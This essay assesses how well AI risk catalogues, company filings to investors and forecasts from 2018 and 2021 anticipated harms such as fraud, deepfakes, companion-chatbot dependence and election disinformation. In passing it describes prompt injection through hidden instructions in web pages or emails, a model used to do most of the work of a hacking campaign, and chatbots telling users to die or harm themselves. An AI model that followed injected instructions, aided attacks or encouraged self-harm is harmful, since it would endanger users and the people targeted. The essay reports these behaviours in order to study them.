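I think this objection largely defeats the claim that researchers have their proportions wrong. It weakens the findings about developers less, because a model card describes one product, and its author usually has some idea of how people will use it. Rao and colleagues give the example of a model that generates video from text. Its developers warned in the card that the model "outputs realistic faces", but not that someone might use the faces to defraud or impersonate people.

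Rao and colleagues do not treat every mismatch as a mistake. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the risks researchers identify but 4% of incidents, and the paper calls the researchers' attention to it "forward-looking". It argues that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so they reach the news late or not at all.

This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it and isn't good evidence against it either. If these harms were merely late, one might expect the number of incidents to have started rising by now, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports no more than three in any year from 2015 to 2025. But a database of events doesn't record a slow decline in wages, so the count would stay low whether the harm was still to come, had already arrived or was never going to happen. Dated forecasts are a fairer test of foresight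 because readers can check each one.

This study also could not have found a category missing from the list, because GPT-4o was instructed to put each case under one of the seven headings and had no option for a case that fitted none of them. It would have put a wholly new kind of incident under the closest heading, and the table would still have looked complete.

### What companies told their investors

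Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the most significant risks to their business or shares in an annual report, and they can face lawsuits and penalties if the report misleads investors. Each report has an exact date and covers the company's own affairs, so it is closer to a prediction than a general catalogue is.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched these reports for more than 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Many of the statements were generic. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

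Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether such warnings had preceded incidents. They pooled 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They excluded 6,771 in which no company registered with the SEC had provided or deployed the AI system, and another 329 that lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident, which left 1,901.

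Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, assigned each incident and each passage about AI in the companies' filings to one of the repository's 24 risk types. On 100 incidents and 100 passages, the researchers compared its labels with a human coder's. Agreement was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's risk type before the incident, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly filing. They also counted it as disclosure afterwards if the company reported the incident itself in one of the shorter filings that companies make between these.

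| Outcome | Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | no | no | 950 | 50.0% |
| Covered | yes | yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | no | yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | yes | no | 7 | 0.4% |

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show the difference between covered and missed incidents. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk and did so again afterwards, so the incident counts as covered. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet disclosed no such risk in its filings before or after, so that incident counts as missed. The seven dropped cases are of little interest because the companies had removed warnings about settled lawsuits or temporary working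 arrangements.

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type that the company never disclosed. Companies deserve little credit for foresight on the other half, because disclosure rose across many risk types at once after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times that a company began to disclose a risk type, of which 94% came in 2023 or later. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Companies seem to have responded much more to the general discussion of AI than to their own incidents. As a result, they missed only 26% of incidents in the first six months of 2026, down from 68% in 2022.

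That improvement did not extend to every kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped security flaws, false information and unreliable performance as *system failures*. They grouped damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and concentration of power as *social system harms*.

| | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 796 | 169 |
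| Risk type disclosed before the incident | 62% | 1% |
| Same, if risk types were shuffled at random | 54% | 29% |
| Risk type disclosed by the next filing | 67% | 2% |

The third row comes from a check for lucky matches. Companies that disclose many risk types will match many incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. For system failures, the real figure is only eight percentage points higher than the shuffled one. For social system harms, the shuffled figure is 29% and the real one is 1%. The gap between system failures and social system harms also appears within individual companies. Microsoft had disclosed the relevant risk type for 60% of its system failures and for none of its social system harms.

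### What a company's silence means

These figures may reflect disclosure law rather than a failure to imagine social harm. A company has to disclose a risk if it is *material*, which means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Harm to other people counts only if it is likely to lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales for the company. A Turkish newspaper that loses most of its readers may have no claim against Google, so Alphabet could foresee the loss and still have no legal reason to mention it.

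Alphabet's case suggests that companies do leave known risks out of their filings. Researchers at its subsidiary DeepMind had listed cheaper disinformation among the risks of language models in their 2022 taxonomy. Yet Alphabet had not disclosed the risk type of any of its social system harms before they occurred. People inside the company knew of at least one of these risks, but presumably nobody thought it mattered enough to shareholders to disclose.

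The wording of the disclosures fits this explanation too. Allmendinger and colleagues found 383 disclosed incidents in the repository's domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations. For 245 of them, the matching passages described harm only to the company, through liability, lost revenue or damage to its reputation.

Companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents, which is harder to explain because scams on a company's own platform might be expected to worry its investors. Often the platform didn't commit the fraud, as when criminals advertised on Facebook with fake videos, and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. A company's size may also affect what it discloses. Amazon had disclosed the risk type in only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of its 72, perhaps because a single incident is trivial next to such a large company's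 revenue.

Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what each incident cost, so they cannot tell whether a missed incident cost the company nothing or the company failed to disclose the cost. They count a missed incident as an absence of disclosure and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. I think the filings are also a poor measure of foresight, since companies can leave out dangers they know about and copy in dangers they have hardly considered. The filings are much better evidence of whose losses a company has to consider when it writes to its shareholders.

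### Complete because vague

These percentages depend on what counts as a match. The main analysis counted a match only if a filing mentioned the same risk type as the incident, out of 24 types. Allmendinger and colleagues then repeated it with two looser rules, first accepting any risk type in the same domain, out of seven, and then accepting any AI harm at all. They also tested a stricter standard on a sample of 94 covered incidents, using two language models to judge whether the filing described the harm for the same kind of system or use. One model found that it did in 46 cases and the other in 51. Applying those proportions to all 845 covered incidents gives the rough estimate in the first row.

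| What counts as a match | Covered | Missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm, same kind of system or use | about 22–24% | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |
| Same risk type (24) | 44.5% | 50.0% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 52.4% | 42.3% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 71.1% | 25.5% | 20% | 33% |

Every row covers the same companies, incidents and filings. A critic could use them to argue that companies had foreseen little, since the companies specifically described the harm in fewer than a quarter of cases, while a company's lawyer could reply that they had warned of AI harm in nearly three quarters.

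This is clearest for social system harms. Companies missed 98% of them when harms were matched by 24 risk types, but 58% when they were matched by seven domains. The repository puts false information and the pollution of the information ecosystem in one domain, so under domain matching, a company that warns its chatbot may make mistakes counts as having warned about damage to a country's shared sense of what is true. Under the loosest rule, the only incidents missed are those at companies whose relevant filings had disclosed no AI harm at all.

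Even when a warning matches an incident on one of the 24 types, the warning can be very vague. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began making things up in long conversations, the incident counted as covered because the company had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed." That warning is too general for any malfunction to disprove it or for an engineer to use it to prevent one. Tesla's warnings, by contrast, describe crashes that happen while its Autopilot driver-assistance system is on. Tesla accounts for 26 of the 46 specific matches that the first model found. At Alphabet, only 5 of 27 sampled incidents had a specific match.

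Anyone can make a threat catalogue, like a company report, complete by making it vague. Making the entries specific enough to act on leaves more cases out. The entry "AI may cause harm" covers every case. "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" is more useful and still broad. A bank or phone company would know what to look for if the entry were "Criminals clone a relative's voice and telephone to ask for bail money", but that entry would miss the same scam by video call.

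The makers of catalogues know about this trade-off. Slattery and colleagues write that the structure of the MIT repository "trades some precision for comprehensiveness". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for people who audit AI systems, describes the repository's limited practical use as "the cost of comprehensiveness" and compares the repository to a map because it doesn't show how to measure any one risk. Rao and colleagues want every entry in a risk list to state at least the situation and context in which the harm might occur. This would make the entries far more useful, but the list would look less complete because many incidents that now fit under a broad heading would no longer match any entry.

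Lists of risks tend to become less predictive when there is pressure to mention everything. Earlier research on cybersecurity, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that companies that disclosed the risk of a breach were more likely to suffer one later. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it, and the link between disclosures and breaches weakened.

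## How well did earlier warnings about AI do?

Catalogue entries and company filings rarely give a date or a number, so it is hard to judge their accuracy afterwards. Three older documents described particular harms in more detail, and enough time has passed to check them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack people over the following five years. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks of the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a year before ChatGPT came out. The domain taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* grew out of this group's work, so any risk missing from the 2021 list had a good chance of being missed there too. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imagined year-by-year history of AI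 from 2022 to 2026.

### Scoring a warning on four points

A warning can be right in one respect and wrong in others, so it helps to score four points separately:

- Kind: did harm of this general sort happen?
- Form: did it happen by the method, and to the people, that the warning described?
- Size: did it do about as much damage as the warning suggested?
- Timing: did it happen when the warning suggested?

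Suppose someone had warned in 2019 that by 2021 criminals would clone grandchildren's voices to rob a million pensioners. If criminals instead started in 2023 and cloned executives' voices to rob a few thousand companies, the warning correctly predicted voice-cloning fraud but was wrong about the timing, the people impersonated, the victims and the scale.

Predicting the wrong size or timing for a harm is misweighting. Predicting the wrong form falls somewhere between misweighting and omission, and it can be just as harmful, because training staff to spot clumsy emails doesn't prepare them for a forged voice on the telephone.

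A vague warning cannot be proved wrong, as some of the companies' filings showed. Brundage and colleagues wrote that "other malicious uses will undoubtedly be invented that we do not currently foresee", which was sensible, but no later event could have disproved it. Weidinger and colleagues noted, for every risk they labelled "anticipated", that someone still had to work out how likely it was and when it would matter. That was honest, but it means these risks cannot be scored on size. It is fair to credit a warning only for what was actually written in it.

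The more details a forecast includes, the less likely they are all to come true. If a story has four independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all four come true is about 41%. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed one of their own from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

The scorer also has to contend with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. In the early 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. Someone reading an old warning about AI today can likewise read an exact prediction into a vague sentence,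 or blame the author for missing something that now looks obvious. Writing down what a passage claims before looking up what happened helps a little, but a reader in 2026 cannot forget what happened over the past eight years.

The table scores eleven warnings. "None given" means the passage made no claim definite enough to check. A passage that plainly treated a harm as major or minor counts as making a claim about size, even if it gave no figure. The taxonomy has no dates, but it excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years away, so a harm counts as on time if it appeared within about three years. Another reader could reasonably score several of the warnings differently.

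| Document | Warning | Kind | Form | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 report | Tailored phishing and impersonation | right | right | none given | harm came later |
| 2018 report | AI-assisted hacking | right | right | none given | harm came later |
| 2018 report | Fake videos of political leaders | right | right | none given | on time |
| 2018 report | Sexual deepfakes | right | right | harm was larger | on time |
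| 2018 report | Attacks by small groups with autonomous drones or robots | partly right | wrong | none given | not within five years |
| 2018 report | Attacks on AI systems themselves | right | partly right | none given | on time |
| 2021 taxonomy | Scams that impersonate someone the victim knows | right | partly right | none given | on time |
| 2021 taxonomy | Malicious computer code | right | partly right | none given | on time |
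| 2021 taxonomy | People treating chatbots as human | right | partly right | harm was larger | on time |
| 2021 essay | Chatbots as friends | right | right | use was larger | came earlier |
| 2021 essay | AI propaganda that divides the internet | partly right | wrong | harm was smaller | not by 2026 |

The warnings did best at predicting the kind of harm and worst at predicting its size. Seven of the eleven contained no checkable claim about size, and the claims in the other four were all wrong.

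### Fraud and hacking

In a 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues expected software to read a victim's online profile and write a message in the style of someone the victim knew. Spear phishing, as security researchers call this, took a lot of work because a person had to research each target. They argued that automation would let criminals do it in bulk, even in languages the criminals did not speak. They also suggested that chatbots might win people's trust over long conversations and "perhaps eventually" appear as another person in a video chat. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

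That case came about a year after the five-year period ended. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they knew of no publicly documented attack in which criminals had used AI, although 62% of those surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within twelve months. The report's five years was a better guess than the survey's twelve months, but still somewhat too short for large-scale fraud.

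The FBI's complaints centre gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the centre recorded 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all online crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Both the 2018 report and the 2021 taxonomy had concentrated on phishing and impersonation. Many investment scams also use those methods, so this is more a difference of emphasis than a failure to anticipate the harm.

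The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. It probably is a floor for the money criminals stole with the help of AI, because a victim who receives a well-written message usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out that investigators would struggle to tell AI's work from human labour or simple automation. But the figure is not a floor for the losses that AI caused, because some of these victims would have lost their money anyway to a fraudster working without AI.

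The taxonomy's account of fraud was accurate but limited to text. Weidinger and colleagues described a model that learns a relative's writing style and converses with the victim over several messages. Their invented example begins with a friendly note about a birthday present. They left out systems that also handle images or other kinds of data, so the video call in Hong Kong was outside their scope, though it used the kind of deception they had described.

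The 2018 report also predicted that AI would help hackers find flaws in software, choose targets and react to defenders' moves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to hack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. This closely matches the form of attack the report had warned of nearly eight years earlier. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues had expected something more modest, a coding assistant that could write simple malicious programs with less and less human help.

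Two other warnings from 2018 were less accurate about the form the harm would take. Brundage and colleagues described attacks on AI systems that used corrupted training data or images altered to fool a classifier, such as a stop sign that a driverless car misreads. Today the best-known attack on chatbots and agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the system will read. Defences designed only for altered images would not have stopped it.

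The report's warnings about physical attacks focused especially on attacks by small groups and individuals. In one scenario, a cleaning robot recognises a finance minister and explodes. Drones have since killed great numbers of people, but mostly in wars between armies, above all in Ukraine, and mostly with human pilots. Belfield's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* cites early examples in support of the report, including a drone that British police failed to deal with for several days at Gatwick airport, but that drone also had a human pilot.

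### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos of real people, made or altered with AI. The 2018 report focused mainly on fake videos of politicians and the damage they might do to public debate. Sexual deepfakes began to spread while the authors were writing, and they added a paragraph about them. The paragraph describes face-swapped pornography on Reddit that was clearly labelled as fictitious. It treats the videos' realism as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see, and barely mentions the women whose faces were used.

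By 2019 this warning clearly had the proportions wrong. The security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online that year and classed 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent. The problem has since spread to children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The increase is partly due to better video generators. It may also be partly due to where the charity's analysts looked, but only an extraordinary change in their methods could explain most of it.

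Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case in the three documents of a harm given too little weight. The report named the harm and described its form correctly, but used it as evidence of a different harm that it treated as more important. A reader who followed the report's emphasis would have worked on authenticating videos of heads of state.

In the same passage, Brundage and colleagues made one practical observation that has held up. They thought the crackdown by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the technique's spread, at least among less skilled users, and that platforms would be important in controlling it.

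### People who treat chatbots as human

In 2021, when few people had held a long conversation with a language model, Weidinger and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to what might happen when people treat one as human. In their example, a user feels anxious and sad and wants a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. They explained that people respond socially to human-like behaviour even when they know a machine is producing it. They predicted misplaced trust, the disclosure of private thoughts and perhaps "the creation of addictive applications".

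This forecast was right about the kind of harm but greatly understated its size. The psychological harm the section names is disappointment when someone uses the model for an unsuitable purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. Attachment is not always harmful, and the estimate depends on software that sorts conversations. But the thousands of Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected up to June 2026 came from people grieving for a withdrawn companion, which is worse than disappointment.

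The taxonomy also contained a more serious warning in its section on false information. It describes a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and the chatbot replied that it thought so. Weidinger and colleagues labelled bad medical advice an "observed" risk and people treating chatbots as human an "anticipated" one. The harm that has since caused the most alarm combines the two. A lonely person confides in a chatbot they trust, and it encourages them to hurt themselves. Sorting risks under separate headings makes a list easier to use, but it can also make such combinations harder to see.

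Kokotajlo came closer on the number of users. In his essay, he predicted that in 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for practical help, and that many would come to treat them as friends. He said in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the real number was already in the billions. He had also expected growth to slow in 2024, because he thought chatbots would by then have reached most of the people who enjoyed them.

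### How others have graded the essay

Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, extracted 35 predictions from the essay's first three years and graded each one.

| Year | Predictions graded | Right | Wrong | Partly right or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

Spicer judged 78% of the predictions for 2022 right, and 44% of those for 2024. A decline is to be expected, because each year of the story builds on the one before. Spicer did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Some of the 35 predictions are also hard to get wrong, such as the one for 2022 that "the hype is building". Spicer had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than those about society. This matters for forecasting harm, because harm depends on what people do with a technology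 as well as on what it can do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised the essay much more warmly. It listed only a few errors: American limits on chip exports to China came in 2022 instead of 2024, an AI system played the negotiation game Diplomacy well three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted rise in propaganda did not happen. Its author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the later scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and so had an interest in the essay's reputation. Kokotajlo himself, though, told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda.

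Kokotajlo had imagined that by 2026 the internet would split into territories, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. In each territory, AI would censor some views and promote others. A Christian coalition would have its own email service, social network and payment system. Some social networks now have a political leaning, but Kokotajlo concedes that AI wasn't needed to create them, and that many left-wing users stayed on X after Elon Musk bought it.

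### The 2024 elections

Many other people expected AI to disrupt politics in 2024. That January, with elections due in countries that were home to billions of people, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The ranking came from a survey of about 1,500 experts and covered all kinds of falsehoods, whether or not AI produced them, but the accompanying text discussed AI prominently. Kokotajlo's essay described campaigns that year using AI to craft whatever content best shifted opinion in polls, and Kamala Harris winning the election.

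Some of this did happen. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received telephone calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote. Studies after the elections, however, found far less than the forecasts had suggested:

- Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined.
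- Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined political uses of AI from around the world that the magazine *Wired* had collected. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. They judged that most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.
- Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024.

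Each count includes only what somebody noticed, and Meta had a reason to prefer a low number. Kokotajlo makes this objection himself in Collier's interview. The people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, and a company that wanted to shift its users' opinions would do it too subtly for outsiders to notice. He thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted, or negligible.

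This reply is fair, because a count of viral deepfakes can't detect a slight change in what millions of people read. But the claim is now weaker than the original forecasts, which predicted disruption that people would see, and few saw any. If influence that nobody sees also counts as confirmation, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the forecasts. Experiments that randomly vary what people see, or the platforms' own records of fake accounts, could show whether a hidden effect exists. Until someone produces that evidence, the warning looks greatly exaggerated, though there may still have been a smaller effect.

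Precautions may explain part of the gap. In February 2024, weeks after the New Hampshire calls, American regulators declared AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal. If measures like this prevented serious harm, the warnings were useful even though the forecast failed. The four-point score does not distinguish needless warnings from those that people heeded in time.

Weidinger and colleagues were more careful about disinformation in 2021. They labelled the risk "anticipated" and reported an opposing view that hiring people to write propaganda might stay cheaper than using a model. They changed the label to "observed" only in their 2022 version.

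### The forecast of 12.7%

Warnings about harm depend on assumptions about what AI will soon be able to do. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prize money for forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

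The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. AI had made almost four years of expected progress in one year. The forecasters had given a score that high a very low probability.

The forecasters also underestimated the score on a test of specialist knowledge (57.1% predicted, 67.5% achieved), but slightly overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them (70.4% predicted, 66.6% achieved). Forecasts of MATH scores soon improved. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that the score had reached 69.6% by June 2023, near the middle of the range he had predicted a year earlier. AI specialists in a separate tournament also did fairly well, but "superforecasters", people with a strong record on questions of all kinds, still forecast too low. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed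 55% in 2024.

More recently, Kokotajlo overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by his own organisation, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. So it would be a mistake to correct every forecast upwards because forecasters underestimated progress on MATH.

The MATH result does show that a catalogue's time limit can exclude risks that turn out to be close. Weidinger and colleagues finished their taxonomy in the summer of 2021, at about the time of these forecasts, and left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away. Anyone who applied that rule to mathematics, using the best forecasts then available, would have left out risks that depended on an ability that arrived within a year.

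### Misweighting or omission?

Seven of the eleven warnings in the table were wrong about the size or timing of a harm, and none was wholly wrong about the kind of harm. The table cannot show whether such errors are more common than omissions, because it includes only harms that someone warned about. A fairer test would start from the harms and look for them in the documents.

| Harm with evidence from 2025 or 2026 | 2018 report | 2021 taxonomy | 2021 essay |
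|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided fraud | yes | yes | no |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | yes | yes | no |
| Sexual deepfakes | in passing | no | no |
| Dependence on companion chatbots | no | yes, as a mild harm | yes |

Every harm appears in at least one document, but each document misses at least one, and five of the table's twelve cells are empty. Most of these gaps were deliberate. Brundage and colleagues covered only malicious uses, Weidinger and colleagues covered only text, and Kokotajlo was writing a story rather than a list. A developer who used one of the documents as a checklist would still have missed the harms it left out. Omission was therefore a common failure of individual documents, but the main failure of the three taken together was giving harms the wrong weight.

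Even this second result rests on little evidence. If the three documents together had covered only half of the harms that matter, four harms chosen at random would still all have been covered one time in sixteen (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). These four were not chosen at random. They are prominent today partly because years of writing about them made journalists, police forces and researchers readier to count them. The documents are not a random sample either, since people still read them largely because their warnings turned out well. Newer forecasts cannot enlarge the sample yet, because it is too early to score the severity rankings that the MIT AI Risk Initiative collected from 272 experts.

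The evidence suggests that earlier warnings misjudged the size or timing of now-recognised harms more often than they missed those harms entirely, at least for a reader who consulted several sources. We can't tell from old warnings how many harms remain unrecognised. None of the three documents describes the grief people feel when a company alters or switches off their AI companion. Rowe and colleagues identified that harm by sorting users' complaints without starting from an existing list of harms.

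## Why are the harms of a spreading technology hard to foresee?

In 2021 few people had an AI companion, so nobody could have observed how people react to losing one. The general problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who studied technology policy and described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

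One of Collingridge's cases was the motor car. In Edwardian Britain, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, the public disliked cars chiefly because of the dust they raised. Cars were still few enough for politicians to discuss drastic limits. In July 1908, one member of Parliament asked the government to consider refusing to register cars that could go faster than 20 miles an hour (Hansard, 1908). Another, Harold Cox, suggested banning vehicles capable of more than 15, because fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the road surface.

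Cox's limit would have prevented many deaths over the following century, but he argued for it because of dust and roads. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not discover until the 1950s that car exhaust was producing the smog over Los Angeles. By then whole cities depended on the car, and no government could have imposed a limit of 15 miles an hour.

Collingridge's work on energy planning shows how acting on a forecast can hide its mistakes. Planners feared a shortage of electricity more than a surplus, so they assumed that demand would grow quickly and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looked correct and nobody learned whether a smaller system would have been enough. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

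### Merton's five causes

The American sociologist Robert Merton had asked a broader question in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), namely why deliberate actions have results that nobody expected. Merton gave five causes:

- Ignorance: people know too little, and learning more takes time and money that they need for other things.
- Error: they misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
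- Immediate interest: they want the intended result so much that they don't consider the others.
- Basic values: they feel bound to act in a certain way whatever the consequences.
- Self-defeating prediction: they hear a forecast and change their behaviour, so the forecast fails.

Merton's example of the last was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. The prediction helped to inspire labour movements, which slowed or prevented what Marx had predicted. The warnings about AI in the 2024 elections may have had a similar effect, if the precautions they prompted did any good. The energy forecasts instead helped to bring about the demand they predicted. In both situations, comparing a forecast with the outcome is a poor test of the reasoning behind the forecast.

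More research can reduce ignorance and some errors. It helps much less with immediate interest, because a company racing to release a product has a reason not to look for problems that would delay it.

These causes apply to every kind of deliberate action. Five more specific mechanisms make the harms of AI hard to list in advance.

### Uses that the maker did not plan

In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, a free set of tools for building machine-learning systems. Two years later a Reddit user called "deepfakes" used it, along with other free software and pictures from the web, to put the faces of actresses into pornographic videos. Within a few months, somebody had turned the method into an app that needed no programming skill. A reviewer examining TensorFlow in 2015 would have found nothing about faces in it, only software for doing mathematics on large tables of numbers.

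Technologies with many possible uses are among the hardest to manage, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how well societies have controlled technological dangers, because their effects depend on what people choose to do with them. Governments then have to regulate the use instead of the product. Use is harder to monitor, and regulating it is more likely to interfere with people's freedom. The article also warns that the term "artificial intelligence" covers very different activities, so a rule aimed at all of them can easily miss the dangerous ones.

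A chatbot is even more open-ended than TensorFlow, because people can use it for tutoring, therapy or help with a crime just by asking in ordinary language. A catalogue that checked each of 100 uses, by each of 10 kinds of user, against the 24 risk types in the MIT repository would have 24,000 entries and would still omit every use beyond those 100.

Some unplanned uses are easy to guess. People had used photography and home video for pornography, so someone was likely to use image software for it too. It would have been harder to guess in 2015 that amateurs would soon make convincing pornographic videos of real women who had never taken part. A catalogue entry for "pornographic misuse" would have done little to protect those women.

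### Faults too rare for testing

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10 million conversations, and its maker tests it on a million. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is about 10% (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000), so the maker will probably find nothing wrong. But if the released product has a billion conversations a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

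The maker would need about 30 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If one million test conversations show no fault, a fault rate above roughly 3 in a million is unlikely. But at a billion conversations a day, there could still be up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. These figures assume that the test conversations resemble real ones and that someone recognises a dangerous answer when it appears.

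Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* examines the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in May 2016. Brown's Tesla was in Autopilot mode when it failed to detect a white truck crossing its path and hit the trailer at 74 miles an hour. Tesla said this was the first known death in about 130 million miles of Autopilot driving. One death is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but if the rate was one in 130 million miles, a million-mile trial would have had less than a 1% chance of including a fatal crash.

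Tesla said Autopilot was in a "public beta phase", which meant that customers were in effect doing some of the testing. The public learned of the crash only when Tesla wrote about it in late June. Stilgoe argues that the lessons of such crashes tend to stay inside the company, and he wants manufacturers to share their data.

Developers can estimate how often some rare faults will occur without waiting for customers to find them. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test question will produce a particular bad answer, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probability in the sample rises in a regular way as they add questions, and they extend this trend to much larger numbers of questions. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000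 times as many questions as the researchers had tested.

This addresses the arithmetic problem above, but only for faults the tester can name, because Jones and colleagues have to choose the bad behaviour before they can estimate how often it will occur. The trend could also fail to hold if the public asks different kinds of questions from those in the test.

### Harms that combine

Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli", so he uploaded an empty package under that name. People downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, and the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's projects mentioned it. Lanyado's package was harmless, but a criminal could have used the same name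 to break into the computers of people who installed it, so what seems like a minor case of false information can become a security risk.

False information and security flaws are separate types in the MIT repository, and neither entry describes what happens when they occur together. The repository's 24 types form 276 possible pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2) and 2,024 triples (24 × 23 × 22 ÷ 6), and no list describes each one. Most are probably unimportant, but if 1% matter, that leaves about 3 pairs and 20 triples.

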